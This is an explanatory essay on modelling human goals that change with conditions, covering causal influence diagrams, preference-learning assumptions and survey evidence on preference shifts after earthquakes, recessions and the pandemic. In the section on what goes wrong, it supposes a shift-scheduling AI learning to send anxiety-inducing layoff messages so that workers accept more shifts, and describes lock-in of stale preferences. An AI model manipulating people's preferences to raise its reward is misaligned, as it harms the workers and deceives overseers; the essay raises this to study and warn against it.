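# Modelling human goals that change with environmental, economic and social conditions

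## What it means to put human goals in a causal model

A causal model of goal-directed behaviour describes how a person's circumstances, choices and goals together produce their behaviour. Economists and psychologists use such models to predict choices, and AI developers rely on them, explicitly or implicitly, when they train a system to do what people prefer. In many of these models, a person has one goal that never changes. But people's goals can change with the conditions around them, such as when there is a flood, a recession, a change in customs or a new technology.

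Suppose a warehouse worker refuses overtime in booms and accepts it in recessions, and the firm installs an AI system to schedule shifts during a boom. After months of refusals, the scheduler correctly infers that the worker prefers a free evening to the pay for an extra shift. It stops offering the worker overtime and gives the shifts to colleagues. When a recession comes, the worker wants all the overtime available, but the scheduler still relies on what it learned in the boom and keeps giving the shifts to colleagues.

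Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the mistake. An overtime shift pays 120 dollars and takes four hours. In the boom, the worker values a free hour at 40 dollars, so a shift leaves the worker 40 dollars worse off (120 − 160). In the recession, the worker values a free hour at 20 dollars, so the same shift leaves the worker 40 dollars better off (120 − 80). If the scheduler withholds thirty shifts that year, the worker is 1,200 dollars worse off by the recession valuation, but the scheduler calculates a benefit of 1,200 dollars because its model still uses 40 dollars an hour.

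### Goals, preferences and utility functions

A goal, as used here, is an outcome that a person acts to bring about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that steers behaviour towards actions likely to achieve it and away from actions unlikely to. Goals can also be combined, as when a runner wants to finish the marathon and avoid injury. They have to be combined before planning. For example, a worker may want both money and evenings at home. The best plan for money alone is to accept every shift, and the best plan for evenings alone is to refuse every shift. Someone who wanted both would accept only the few shifts that pay double, but no mixture of those two plans would select those shifts.

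A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. The scheduler has evidence about the worker's preferences, since the worker ranks an evening above a shift with each refusal. A model represents the goal as a utility function, which turns such rankings into numbers, higher for outcomes the person prefers. For the worker it could be pay minus *v* times the hours worked, where *v* is the value of a free hour. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them all changes no choice.

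People disagree about whether the utility function also stands for something in the worker's head. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. They build a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, on that idea. On this view, the utility function is a hypothesis about behaviour, and "the worker values free time at 40 dollars an hour" is right to the extent that it predicts what the worker accepts and refuses. Someone who thinks of goals as mental states would add that the hypothesis could predict well for a while and still be wrong about the worker.

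### The worker's decision as a graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which others, with no loops. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. The graph shows only these causal links. A model also needs a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes, and the product of these distributions gives the probability of any combination of events.

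The worker's graph needs five variables: the state of the economy (boom or recession), the worker's choice about overtime, pay, free hours, and the worker's utility. An arrow runs from the economy to the choice. Arrows run from the choice to pay and to free hours, and from each of those to utility.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside to see what changes. It affects only what lies downstream of that variable. Suppose that one year in five is a recession year, and that the worker accepts overtime with probability 0.9 in a recession and 0.1 in a boom. An outsider who sees the worker accept a shift should put the chance of a recession at 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent. If the firm makes overtime compulsory, which is do(overtime = yes), seeing the worker on shift gives the outsider no information about the economy, so the chance stays at 20 percent. In the product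 of probabilities, the intervention removes only the factor for how the worker chooses.

A causal influence diagram adds the worker's goal to the graph by labelling some variables as decisions and some as utilities; the rest are chance variables. In the example that Everitt and colleagues use, a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. Arrows into a decision, unlike other arrows, show what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The diagram supplies probabilities for everything except the decisions. A policy supplies those by giving the probability of each action in each situation, as the pair 0.9 and 0.1 does above. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

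This diagram does not explain the worker's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove a test for which observations can be useful to a decision-maker. Roughly, an observation can help only if it adds information about a utility that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the decision-maker's other knowledge already provide. The economy fails this test because its only arrow goes into the decision. With *v* at 40, the best policy is to refuse in both booms and recessions, and with *v* at 20, it is to accept in both. The worker's choice instead varies with the economy, so the diagram is missing an arrow. That arrow might run from the economy to the utility function, which would mean that the goal changes. Or it might run from the economy to something else the utility depends on, such as a partner's wages, which would mean that the household's situation changes but the goal does not.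 We cannot tell which from the shift records alone.

### The claim that goals follow conditions

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take it as a fact that human goals are "dynamically updated in response to shifting environmental, economic, and societal conditions". They write this while criticising causal influence diagrams, which they say model a single agent whose utility is not affected by other agents' decisions. They then discuss two mice looking for the same cheese, and eventually conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

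The only work cited for the 2025 claim about human goals is John Searle's 1990 essay "Collective Intentions and Actions", a work of philosophy about what makes an action something people do together. In one of its cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They are not acting together, but a dance troupe making the same movements as a performance would be. The rain does give everyone in the park a new aim, but Searle uses the example to separate joint action from coincidence, and it is not evidence of how recessions or disasters affect people's goals. Empirical support for the claim has to come from other work. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, survey several decades of research in psychology, economics and sociology on how preferences change.

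The significance of the claim that human goals change with conditions depends on what counts as a goal. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives two everyday examples. A hungry person looks for food and, once fed, turns to other things. A cyclist on the way to meet a friend gets a flat tyre, and the immediate goal becomes fixing the bicycle. Goals clearly change in this sense, but the cyclist still wants to see the friend. The claim is close to trivial if it covers only such intermediate goals, but it becomes interesting, and open to doubt, when it concerns what people want for its own sake.

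Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related difficulty when they ask whether their mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The worker's goal can also be described narrowly or broadly. "Work overtime" comes and goes with the economy, while "keep the household solvent" may never change. A modeller who describes goals narrowly will therefore find more change than one who describes them broadly, even with identical data.

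The claim, if true, also doesn't rule out causal influence diagrams. The definition that Everitt and colleagues give allows an arrow from the economy to a utility variable, but modellers have to add it themselves, and in most AI work they don't.

### Why modellers keep the goal fixed

A fixed goal specification gives a person one utility function for all times and conditions. In AI, it is usually a reward function that scores each step of an interaction, and developers train the system to maximize the expected total score. The function has no term for the date or the state of the economy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods for fitting AI to human preferences use this kind of fixed specification.

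In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for language models, people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the system learns to score well on that model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that the target stays fixed once the comparisons are collected, so the deployed system works towards "a static snapshot of preferences". They also describe a personalised assistant that fixes its target by adopting its current estimate of the user's preferences. The scheduler could go wrong because its vendor trained it on thousands of workers' choices from boom years, or because it built a profile of this one worker and used it for too long.

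Assuming that a person has a single, fixed reward function is reasonable, mainly because it keeps the model tractable. "The best policy" then has a definite meaning. Carroll and colleagues show that if a person can have several reward functions over time, there may be no policy that is best by all of them, and the modeller has to choose between the person's earlier and later evaluations. Kanwal and Tran, who want to drop the assumption, grant that it makes formal modelling possible.

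Economists have a sharper version of the argument, which Carroll and colleagues trace to a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker. Stigler and Becker argued that explanations based on changed tastes tend to be ad hoc. Anyone can say after the fact that the worker's tastes changed, so such an explanation can fit whatever the worker does next. They thought it better to hold tastes fixed and look for a change in income or prices. This is a sensible working rule, and a modeller who wants to let goals vary should have to show that the simpler explanation fails. Carroll and colleagues accept that the added complexity is a risk, but they argue that AI systems can influence what people want and that this matters too much to leave out.

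A shortage of data also favours treating goals as fixed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard approach in moral applications of AI is to ask people for their preferences once. The paper's own study suggests that this is because repeated surveys cost money and lose participants. The researchers paid participants 12 dollars an hour to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed three or more sessions and 132 completed all five. Modelling more goals also requires estimating more weights. Each patient in the study had eight features, so a simple model needs eight weights, and a model with separate goals for booms and recessions would need sixteen. Answers collected only during a boom would provide no data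 for estimating the eight recession weights.

Many interactions are also short. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet will want the same repair ten minutes later, so modelling a changing goal would add work without improving accuracy. The assumption that goals stay fixed becomes less reasonable over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of learning one person's reward function twice, 80 years apart. A shift scheduler that runs for ten years falls between these cases, and a recession is likely during that time.

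### What goes wrong

The most obvious failure is wrong predictions, which the kidney study measured. Keswani and colleagues included the same six comparisons twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Models trained on the answers had error rates 5–16% higher for participants whose choices and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for stable participants, and the errors for the unstable group grew over time. These results are evidence that answers from a single round of questions go out of date, but weaker evidence that goals changed. Some participants seem to have answered partly at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive, and the study did not test any change in economic or social conditions.

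Lock-in occurs when an AI system holds people to earlier goals that they might otherwise have given up. It is harder to notice than a wrong prediction because the system's actions help to make its old model true. The worker gets no overtime offers in the recession, stops asking, and cuts spending to match. When the vendor retrains the scheduler a year later, the new data show a worker who neither works overtime nor asks for it. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not end lock-in, because by then people may express the preference that the system has kept in place.

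The last failure is an incentive to change the person. A preference state, written θ, is a variable that records which utility function someone has at a given time. A fixed reward function leaves θ out, but every piece of feedback still depends on some θ, and the details of training determine which one. If the system's score at each step depends on the person's θ at that step, the system can raise its total score by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues formalise this in the dynamic reward MDP, a model in which the AI's actions can alter θ. Suppose the firm rewards the scheduler for each overtime shift a worker accepts. Messages about layoffs elsewhere in the industry make workers anxious, and anxious workers accept more shifts. A scheduler that can send such messages may learn this by trial and error, even if nobody at the firm intended it. If a recession begins in the same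 month, the shift records will look the same whether the economy or the scheduler caused a worker to start taking overtime.

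## Which conditions change what people want

Someone modelling the warehouse worker needs to know whether a recession could change how much the worker values a free evening, even if the scheduler does nothing to influence it. The best evidence on such questions comes from surveys that economists were already running when an earthquake or a pandemic struck. Almost all of it concerns how people feel about risk and delay, which is quite different from how much they value free time.

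### What the surveys measure

A risk preference is how much expected gain a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, and a time preference is how much extra a person wants in return for waiting. Neither is a goal. For example, someone who wants only money, and whose utility equals the number of dollars, prefers a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars to a certain 40, because the gamble has an expected utility of 50. If utility is instead the square root of the number of dollars, the certain 40 dollars has a utility of 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the person takes the 40. Both functions rank more money above less, so the person has the same goal in both cases and differs only in which gambles they accept. A modeller should record this as a change in the preference state θ, since the utility function is different, but should not call it a new goal.

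A worker who becomes more averse to risk in a recession might take overtime to build up savings in case of a layoff, while still valuing a free hour at 40 dollars.

Economists study risk and time preferences partly because they had long assumed that these preferences stay constant when incomes and prices change. The surveys therefore test Stigler and Becker's rule that tastes stay fixed quite directly, but test the broader claim about human goals only indirectly.

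### Disasters

*Shaking Things Up* (Beine, Charness and colleagues, 2020) reports on a survey about emigration that began in Tirana, Albania, at the end of August 2019. An earthquake struck on 21 September, and a stronger one killed 52 people on 26 November. The interviewers gave each person 100 tokens, worth about 8 euros in total. People could keep the tokens or put some in a bag that paid back triple or nothing with equal probability. A token in the bag returned 1.5 tokens on average, so someone indifferent to risk would put in all 100. People put in an average of 41.7 tokens before the first earthquake, 33.6 between the two, and 23.4 after the second. The drop of 18 tokens is more than four times the gap between women and men.

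People also became less patient. They chose between 1,000 lek now and a larger sum in a month, which rose in steps from 1,100 to as much as 2,590 lek until they agreed to wait. After the earthquakes, they required a larger sum before they would wait. This result is less certain than the one about risk, because 717 of the 1,502 participants never agreed to wait, and Beine and colleagues suspect that some doubted they would get the money. An earthquake could easily add to such doubts. The token game avoids this problem because the odds are stated and the same for everyone.

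The second earthquake had an effect at least as large as the first. Beine and colleagues conclude that the experiences accumulate, because the second should have added little if people had simply learned that Tirana has earthquakes. But they interviewed different people in each period, including only 198 before the first earthquake. They also stopped about five weeks after the second, so we can't tell from these data whether the change lasted.

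*Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) gives better evidence on how long changes last. It compared the same 3,221 people before and after Japan's great earthquake of March 2011. In a national survey a month or two before the earthquake, and again ten or eleven months after it, they said how much they would pay for a 50 percent chance of 100,000 yen (about 1,000 dollars). Men in places that shook harder had become more willing to take risks. A tenfold increase in ground acceleration was associated with a 5.3 percent fall in men's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly people avoid gambles. That is about half the gap between men and women before the earthquake. Women showed no robust change. The effect on men was about the same size five years later, and men in the hardest-hit places also gambled more.

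Albanians became more cautious and Japanese men less cautious, and findings within Germany also conflict. *Storm Damage and Risk Preferences* (Kahsay and Osberghaus, 2018) found that household heads were more risk-seeking after a storm had damaged their finances or health, and that a storm without damage had no detectable effect. *The Impact of Climate Change on Risk Aversion and Mitigation Behavior* (Avdeenko and Eryilmaz, 2021) found that exposure to the 2013 floods reduced people's willingness to take risks by 4.85 percent, an effect still detectable up to five years later.

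### Why the directions differ

Part of the explanation may be whether people have lost something. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and they tend to avoid gambles over gains but accept them over losses. A family whose house has flooded may still think of its old wealth as normal and gamble to regain it. Savage, Page and Torgler (2012), in *Variation in risk seeking behavior in a natural experiment on large losses*, offered homeowners in Brisbane either 10 dollars or a scratch card with a small chance of winning 500,000 dollars. Flood victims who faced large losses in property value were 50 percent more likely to take the card. The loss explanation also fits the German studies fairly well, since Kahsay and Osberghaus looked at people who had suffered damage, while many people exposed to a flood lose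 little and may only be frightened by it.

An explanation based on material losses doesn't fit the Japanese survey, in which some men became more tolerant of risk after the earthquake. Most of these men had felt the shaking but hadn't lost a home to the tsunami. Only 6 of the 226 municipalities surveyed had any residents in flooded areas, and controlling for income, assets and property values hardly changed the result.

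Emotion may also change people's willingness to take risks. In laboratory studies, fear tends to make people cautious and anger tends to make them bold, so the same disaster could make one person take fewer risks and another take more. Hanaoka and colleagues mention evidence that emotional responses partly explain why men and women differ in their attitudes to risk. There is also a purely economic argument that a person who faces a large risk they can't avoid, such as another earthquake, has reason to take fewer of the risks they can avoid.

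Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies were designed. Most begin after a disaster and compare people who were hit hard with people who were not. When Hanaoka and colleagues made this comparison with their own data, ignoring the answers from before the earthquake, the effect on men disappeared. Risk-averse people had tended to live where the government predicted fewer large earthquakes, so the places already differed before the earthquake. *The Long Run Effects of Earthquakes on Individuals' Behaviour and Preferences* (Attanasi, Nese and colleagues, 2026) may have the same problem. It compares people in an Italian earthquake zone with people in similar towns far from the epicentre, and finds that the survivors were more trusting and more averse to risk, but it has no measurements from before the earthquake.

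The result also depends on the game used to measure risk aversion. In an American study of the COVID-19 pandemic, Aksoy and colleagues found that risk aversion fell when they used an investment task like the Albanian one but rose when they used a list of paired lotteries.

A modeller can therefore justify an arrow from a disaster to θ, but has no good basis for fixing the sign of the effect in advance. The modeller has to estimate the sign from data on the people being modelled, ideally from the same people before and after the disaster.

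### Recessions and financial crises

The usual explanation of how recessions change people is that people give extra weight to their own experience. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested this in "Depression Babies" (2011), using surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through poor stock market returns said they were less willing to take financial risks, and fewer of them owned shares.

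Malmendier and Nagel gave the return from *k* years ago a weight proportional to (age − *k*) raised to a power λ, which they estimated from the data. When λ is positive, recent years count for more, but every year of a person's life still has some weight. With λ equal to 1, last year's return gets 6.7 percent of the total weight for a 30-year-old and 3.3 percent for a 60-year-old. The same crash therefore affects the younger person about twice as much, and its influence fades over decades as new years are added. However, people with bad experiences were also more pessimistic about future returns, so some of what they learned was a belief, and a pessimist will avoid shares without being any more averse to risk.

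In "Growing up in a Recession" (2014), Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo used American surveys from 1972 to 2010 to compare people whose regions had been through a recession when they were aged 18 to 25 with people whose regions had not. Those who had been through one were more in favour of government redistribution, and the difference lasted. They also believed more strongly that success depends on luck. IZA's *How earthquakes affect social preferences* explains that a person who credits success to merit may revise that belief after sudden bad luck, and support redistribution as a result. Such a person may have wanted a fair society all along and only changed their mind about what it requires.

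*Long-Term Consequences of Growing up in a Recession on Risk Preferences* (Shigeoka, 2019) makes the same kind of regional comparison in Japan. Men who experienced severe economic conditions in their youth gave more risk-averse survey answers as adults. Their working lives showed the same difference, as they were less likely to be self-employed and stayed longer with one employer.

The effects of crises that people experience as adults seem to fade faster, although the evidence is thin. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 crisis and found that the clients had become substantially more risk averse. Sakha (2019) followed people in rural Thailand over five years and found that their risk aversion was high during the crisis and returned towards normal afterwards.

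Sakha's results also suggest that a crisis affecting everyone changes risk preferences more than a household's own misfortune does. Changes in a family's income, employment or health had no clear effect on risk preferences, and a review by Chuang and Schechter (2015) reached a similar conclusion. In the overtime model, the worker's own pay may therefore be a poor proxy for the recession. A worker with secure hours who hears about layoffs every evening might change more than one who has had a pay cut and expects to recover. A modeller should record the state of the regional economy and the household's finances as separate variables.

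### The pandemic

*Permanent Instability of Preferences after COVID-19 Crisis* (Boutin, Petifour and Megzari, 2023) reports repeated measurements of preferences among women who worked in the informal sector in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The researchers interviewed 871 women in January 2020 and again that June, and reached 366 of them a third time in January 2022. All the gambles in the interviews were hypothetical.

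| | January to June 2020 | January 2020 to January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion over gains | +12% | +11% |
| Risk aversion over losses | −47% | −46% |
| Impatience | +20% | +15% |

The women became more cautious when they could win money and much more willing to take risks when they could lose it, the pattern prospect theory predicts. Very little of the change had worn off after two years.

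Boutin and colleagues then asked which women had changed most. Neither losing a job nor having a low income made a difference. The changes were larger among women who had trouble getting food or water, feared an economic collapse, or got their news mainly from social networks. By July 2020 the country had recorded only about 1,000 cases and 54 deaths, and the researchers conclude that the pandemic acted mainly through emotion. That seems plausible, but everyone in the sample went through the pandemic. Without an unaffected group for comparison, its effects can't be separated from those of anything else that changed in Ouagadougou over those two years.

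In the Netherlands, people's preferences barely changed during the pandemic. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Robustness of Preferences during a Crisis*, surveyed 1,035 people in four waves, from just before the initial lockdown to April 2021, and paid one participant in ten according to their choices. Out of nine choices between a safer and a riskier option, people picked the safer one 6.6 times on average in the first wave and 6.5, 6.3 and 6.1 times in the later ones. Patience hardly changed. When asked how much of an 80-euro prize they would share with someone who had won nothing, people gave an average of 23.5 euros before the pandemic and 24.9 at the end. None of these differences was statistically significant.

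The Dutch study could have missed a change of half a safe choice, because its first wave had only 125 people and nobody took part twice. It could easily have missed a shift as small as the one in Japan, but not one as large as Albania's. The fall in tokens in Albania was a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which would be about 1.5 safe choices on the Dutch scale.

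The pandemic also did much less economic harm to the Dutch participants. In April 2020, 73 percent of them said it had not changed their finances. A year later, twice as many said their finances had improved as said they had worsened. Bokern and colleagues did find hints of a small shift in people whose finances or career prospects had suffered. "The pandemic" is therefore too coarse a variable for a model, because its economic effects ranged from hunger to extra savings.

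The results from France fall in between. *Preferences after pan(dem)ics* (Gassmann, Malézieux and colleagues, 2022) found that patience and risk aversion both fell during the lockdown and moved back towards their earlier levels within four months. The participants were students, and the pre-pandemic figures came from a comparable group several years earlier.

### Generations, age and other people

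These studies all follow an event over months or years, but values may also change much more slowly, as one generation replaces another. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who developed this idea from the 1970s onwards, argued that people most value whatever is scarce and that their priorities largely settle before adulthood. He expected someone who grew up hungry to keep caring about economic security even when rich, and someone who grew up comfortable to care more about freedom and self-expression.

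In Inglehart's best-known survey question, people choose the most important aims for their country from a list of four: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. The question is about what people want to bring about, so it comes closer to measuring goals than any lottery does.

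A hypothetical example illustrates how slow the process is. Suppose that adults live for 60 years after they turn 18, that 10 percent of the oldest generation are postmaterialists, and that 40 percent of the youngest are. If one sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, the overall share rises by half a percentage point a year, even though nobody has changed their mind. A firm that retrains its scheduler on each year's new staff could see the same kind of drift, which would not show that its existing workers want something new.

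Inglehart's critics first objected to his survey question. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that its list mentions prices but not jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, people worried about work had no reason to choose "rising prices", and many of them were classified as postmaterialist. Raymond Duch and Michael Taylor argued in 1993 that education and economic conditions at the time of the survey explained the answers better than childhood conditions did. Inglehart accepted that inflation affects the answers in the short run, but held that the gaps between generations remained.

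No survey question can separate the effects of age, generation and current conditions, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. If 25-year-olds today differ from 65-year-olds today, the cause could be their age or their generation. Following both groups for ten years doesn't settle which, because the events of those years could also change them. Giuliano and Spilimbergo, like Shigeoka, partly avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age whose regions had different recessions.

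The evidence on ageing has the same problem. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2017) followed people in large Dutch and German panels and found that willingness to take risks declines steadily until about 65 and more slowly after that. Boutin and colleagues, by contrast, summarise the literature as showing that people become less risk-averse and more patient with age. In the Dutch pandemic survey, older people were more cautious than younger people in one risk task and no different in another.

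According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen, goals change with age because people who feel that time is running out care less about meeting new people and more about those they are already close to. In her theory, the change depends on this feeling rather than on age itself, which is only its most common cause. Helene Fung, Carstensen and a colleague found that young adults in Hong Kong came to share older people's preference for familiar company as the 1997 handover to China approached. If that is right, a political event produced within months a change that normally takes decades of ageing.

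People also pick up wants from those around them. Hanaoka and colleagues cite a German study in which children's attitudes to risk resembled those of their region, even after the researchers had accounted for the parents' attitudes. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread across Brazil of a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Women in areas that received the network later had fewer children. Such imitation takes years to show up in births, though the wish for a smaller family may well come sooner. Birth records alone don't show whether the women wanted fewer children or had learned that a small family was acceptable.

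Some changes come from people's own past behaviour. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009), students who had been paid to go to the gym for a few weeks still went more often than before after the payments stopped. Aspirations also adapt to circumstances. In the 1970s, the economist Bernard van Praag found that the income people describe as sufficient rises with the income they have. After two years of overtime during a recession, the worker may be in the habit of accepting shifts, or the household may be used to the larger pay. Either could lead the worker to keep accepting shifts well into the next boom. A model in which θ depends only on the current state of the economy would predict refusals as soon as the recession ended.

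### The evidence for stability

In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) reviews this literature and concludes that risk preferences are moderately stable but do change, contrary to the standard assumption. She distinguishes two meanings of "stable". Psychologists call a trait stable if people keep their rank order, so that the most cautious person in a group is still the most cautious ten years later. Economists have usually meant that each person's own level of the trait stays the same.

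Changes in what people want can matter a great deal in practice even when their rank order stays the same. Suppose three workers value a free hour at $40, $35 and $32 in a boom, and at $20, $17.50 and $16 in a recession. If overtime pays $30 an hour in both periods, all three refuse it in the boom and accept it in the recession. A scheduler could still use the boom data to decide whom to ask first, but not to predict how many will accept in the recession. A high correlation between two surveys is therefore weak evidence for a fixed utility function, because it can occur even when everyone's valuations have changed.

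Schildberg-Hörisch proposes treating each person's risk preference as a distribution instead of a single number. The average shifts slowly with age and may jump after a shock, and a person can depart from it temporarily when stressed or tired. Researchers who follow up only once, shortly after a crisis, can't distinguish a jump in the average from a temporary departure. The Albanian result could be either, but the Japanese result is hard to explain as stress because it was still present after five years.

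Ordinary inconsistency, such as Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney study, also limits how small a change all these measurements can detect. Answers in a game may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside it. Beine and colleagues cite work on Dutch adults in which measured risk preferences were not significantly related to what the same people did with their money. A measure that doesn't track behaviour can't show whether people have changed, so this weakens the evidence both for and against change.

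There is fairly strong evidence that large shared shocks can change risk preferences, and weaker evidence that they change goals. The studies that measured the same people before and after an event mostly used questions about lotteries. Those that used questions about aims, redistribution or family size mostly compared different people, or couldn't separate wants from beliefs. For the overtime model, it is reasonable to let the value of a free hour vary with the economy and test whether the data support this, but the evidence provides no figure to set in advance.

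| Condition | What shifts | How fast | Does it revert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in Albania (Beine and colleagues) | More risk aversion and impatience | Within weeks | Unknown; the survey ended after about five weeks |
| Earthquake in Japan (Hanaoka and colleagues) | Men take more risks | Within a year | Not within five years |
| Storm damage in Germany (Kahsay and Osberghaus) | Household heads take more risks | Between survey rounds | Unknown |
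| Floods in Germany (Avdeenko and Eryilmaz) | Less willingness to take risks | Between survey rounds | Still detectable up to five years later |
| Recession in youth (Shigeoka; Giuliano and Spilimbergo) | More risk aversion in Japanese men; more support for redistribution in the US | Over the years of early adulthood | Mostly not |
| Financial crisis in adulthood (Sakha) | More risk aversion | During the crisis | Largely, within five years |
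| Pandemic in Burkina Faso (Boutin and colleagues) | More caution over gains, less over losses, more impatience | Within six months | Hardly at all after two years |
| Pandemic in France (Gassmann and colleagues) | Less patience and less risk aversion | During the lockdown | Partly, within four months |
| Pandemic in the Netherlands (Bokern and colleagues) | No robust change | – | – |
| Security in childhood (Inglehart) | Which national aims people put first | Over decades, as generations replace each other | Disputed; answers also move with inflation |
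| Ageing (Dohmen and colleagues) | Less willingness to take risks, though studies disagree | Over decades | No sign of it |
| Social norms (La Ferrara and colleagues) | Number of children | Over years | Unknown |

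## How to tell a changed goal from a changed belief, budget or mood

So far we have treated the worker's switch to overtime in the recession as a fall in the value the worker places on a free hour, from 40 dollars to 20, but other explanations fit the shift records just as well. The firm needs to know which one is right because they predict different behavior. For example, if the worker fears a layoff, a job guarantee would end the interest in overtime, whereas a worker with a new goal would keep accepting shifts.

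### Four explanations for the same switch

If the goal has changed, the worker now values the free time a shift takes up at 80 dollars instead of 160, so accepting a shift that pays 120 dollars leaves the worker 40 dollars better off.

The worker may instead have a new belief. Suppose losing the job would cost the worker 8,000 dollars, and the worker now thinks each extra shift lowers the chance of a layoff by one percentage point. Each shift then brings 80 dollars' worth of job security on top of the pay. The worker again gains 40 dollars (120 + 80 − 160), although a free hour is still worth 40 dollars to them.

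A tighter budget has the same effect. Suppose the worker's partner loses some hours and the household's income falls from 2,000 to 1,200 dollars a week. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, each dollar now matters 1.67 times as much, and the 120 dollars is worth about what 200 dollars was worth in the boom. The household has the same utility function and has only moved to a poorer point on it. But a modeller who asks how many dollars the worker wants for an hour of free time would see the price drop from 40 to 24, and could easily mistake this for a new goal.

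The last explanation is noise. A common model of noisy choice makes the probability of accepting equal to 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better off accepting leaves the person and β is how consistently the person picks the better option. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine learning researchers arrived at this type of formula separately. In the boom, Δ is −40 dollars and the worker accepts 10 percent of the time, so β is about 0.055. If stress or tiredness cuts β to 0.01, the worker accepts 40 percent of the time even though the worker's goals haven't changed. Extra noise can't raise the figure above 50 percent while refusing is still the better option, so it doesn't explain a worker who accepts 90 percent of the time in the recession.

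It could still mislead a modeller about smaller changes. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard preference-learning methods use one fixed β and treat all human error as uniform noise. If the tired worker accepted 40 percent of shifts, a modeller who kept β fixed at 0.055 would infer that the value of a free hour had fallen from 40 dollars to about 32.

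A mood can make choices noisier or push them consistently in one direction. An anxious worker who accepts offers on some days and refuses similar ones on others is making noisy choices. If the anxiety lasts for months and always pushes towards accepting, the worker behaves exactly like someone with a different utility function, and only later observations can show whether the change is temporary.

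### Why more shift records don't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a record of choices, however long, can't single out one explanation. The paper models a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits the evidence if p(R) equals the policy the person follows. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

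Three strange accounts of the worker therefore fit any record the firm could collect. The worker might want nothing and act purely out of routine. The worker might want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Or the worker might want the opposite of what they do, and choose the worst option every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. The three strange accounts need little code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible. A believable account also has to include the size of each human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that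 believable accounts are always more complex. They also prove that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length. A sensible worker who likes free evenings is therefore about as simple to describe as a perverse worker who hates them.

This kind of ambiguity matters a great deal in scheduling, because the scheduler would protect a worker's evenings if the worker likes them and fill them if the worker hates them. In physics it is harmless. As the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use.

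The same reasoning applies to a change in behaviour. A modeller can explain the worker's switch to overtime by a new planner with the same reward function, or by a new reward function with the same planner. Any claim that someone's goal has changed therefore relies on an assumption about how that person makes choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. It seems reasonable to assume that the worker usually picks the option they judge better, but sometimes makes mistakes. This assumption rules out the perverse accounts, but not the belief and budget explanations, in which the worker is perfectly rational.

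Beliefs are hard to separate from goals for another reason. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person judges an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. Only the total affects the choice, so a worker who thinks a shift cuts the risk of an $8,000 loss by one percentage point behaves just like one who thinks it cuts the risk of a $4,000 loss by two points.

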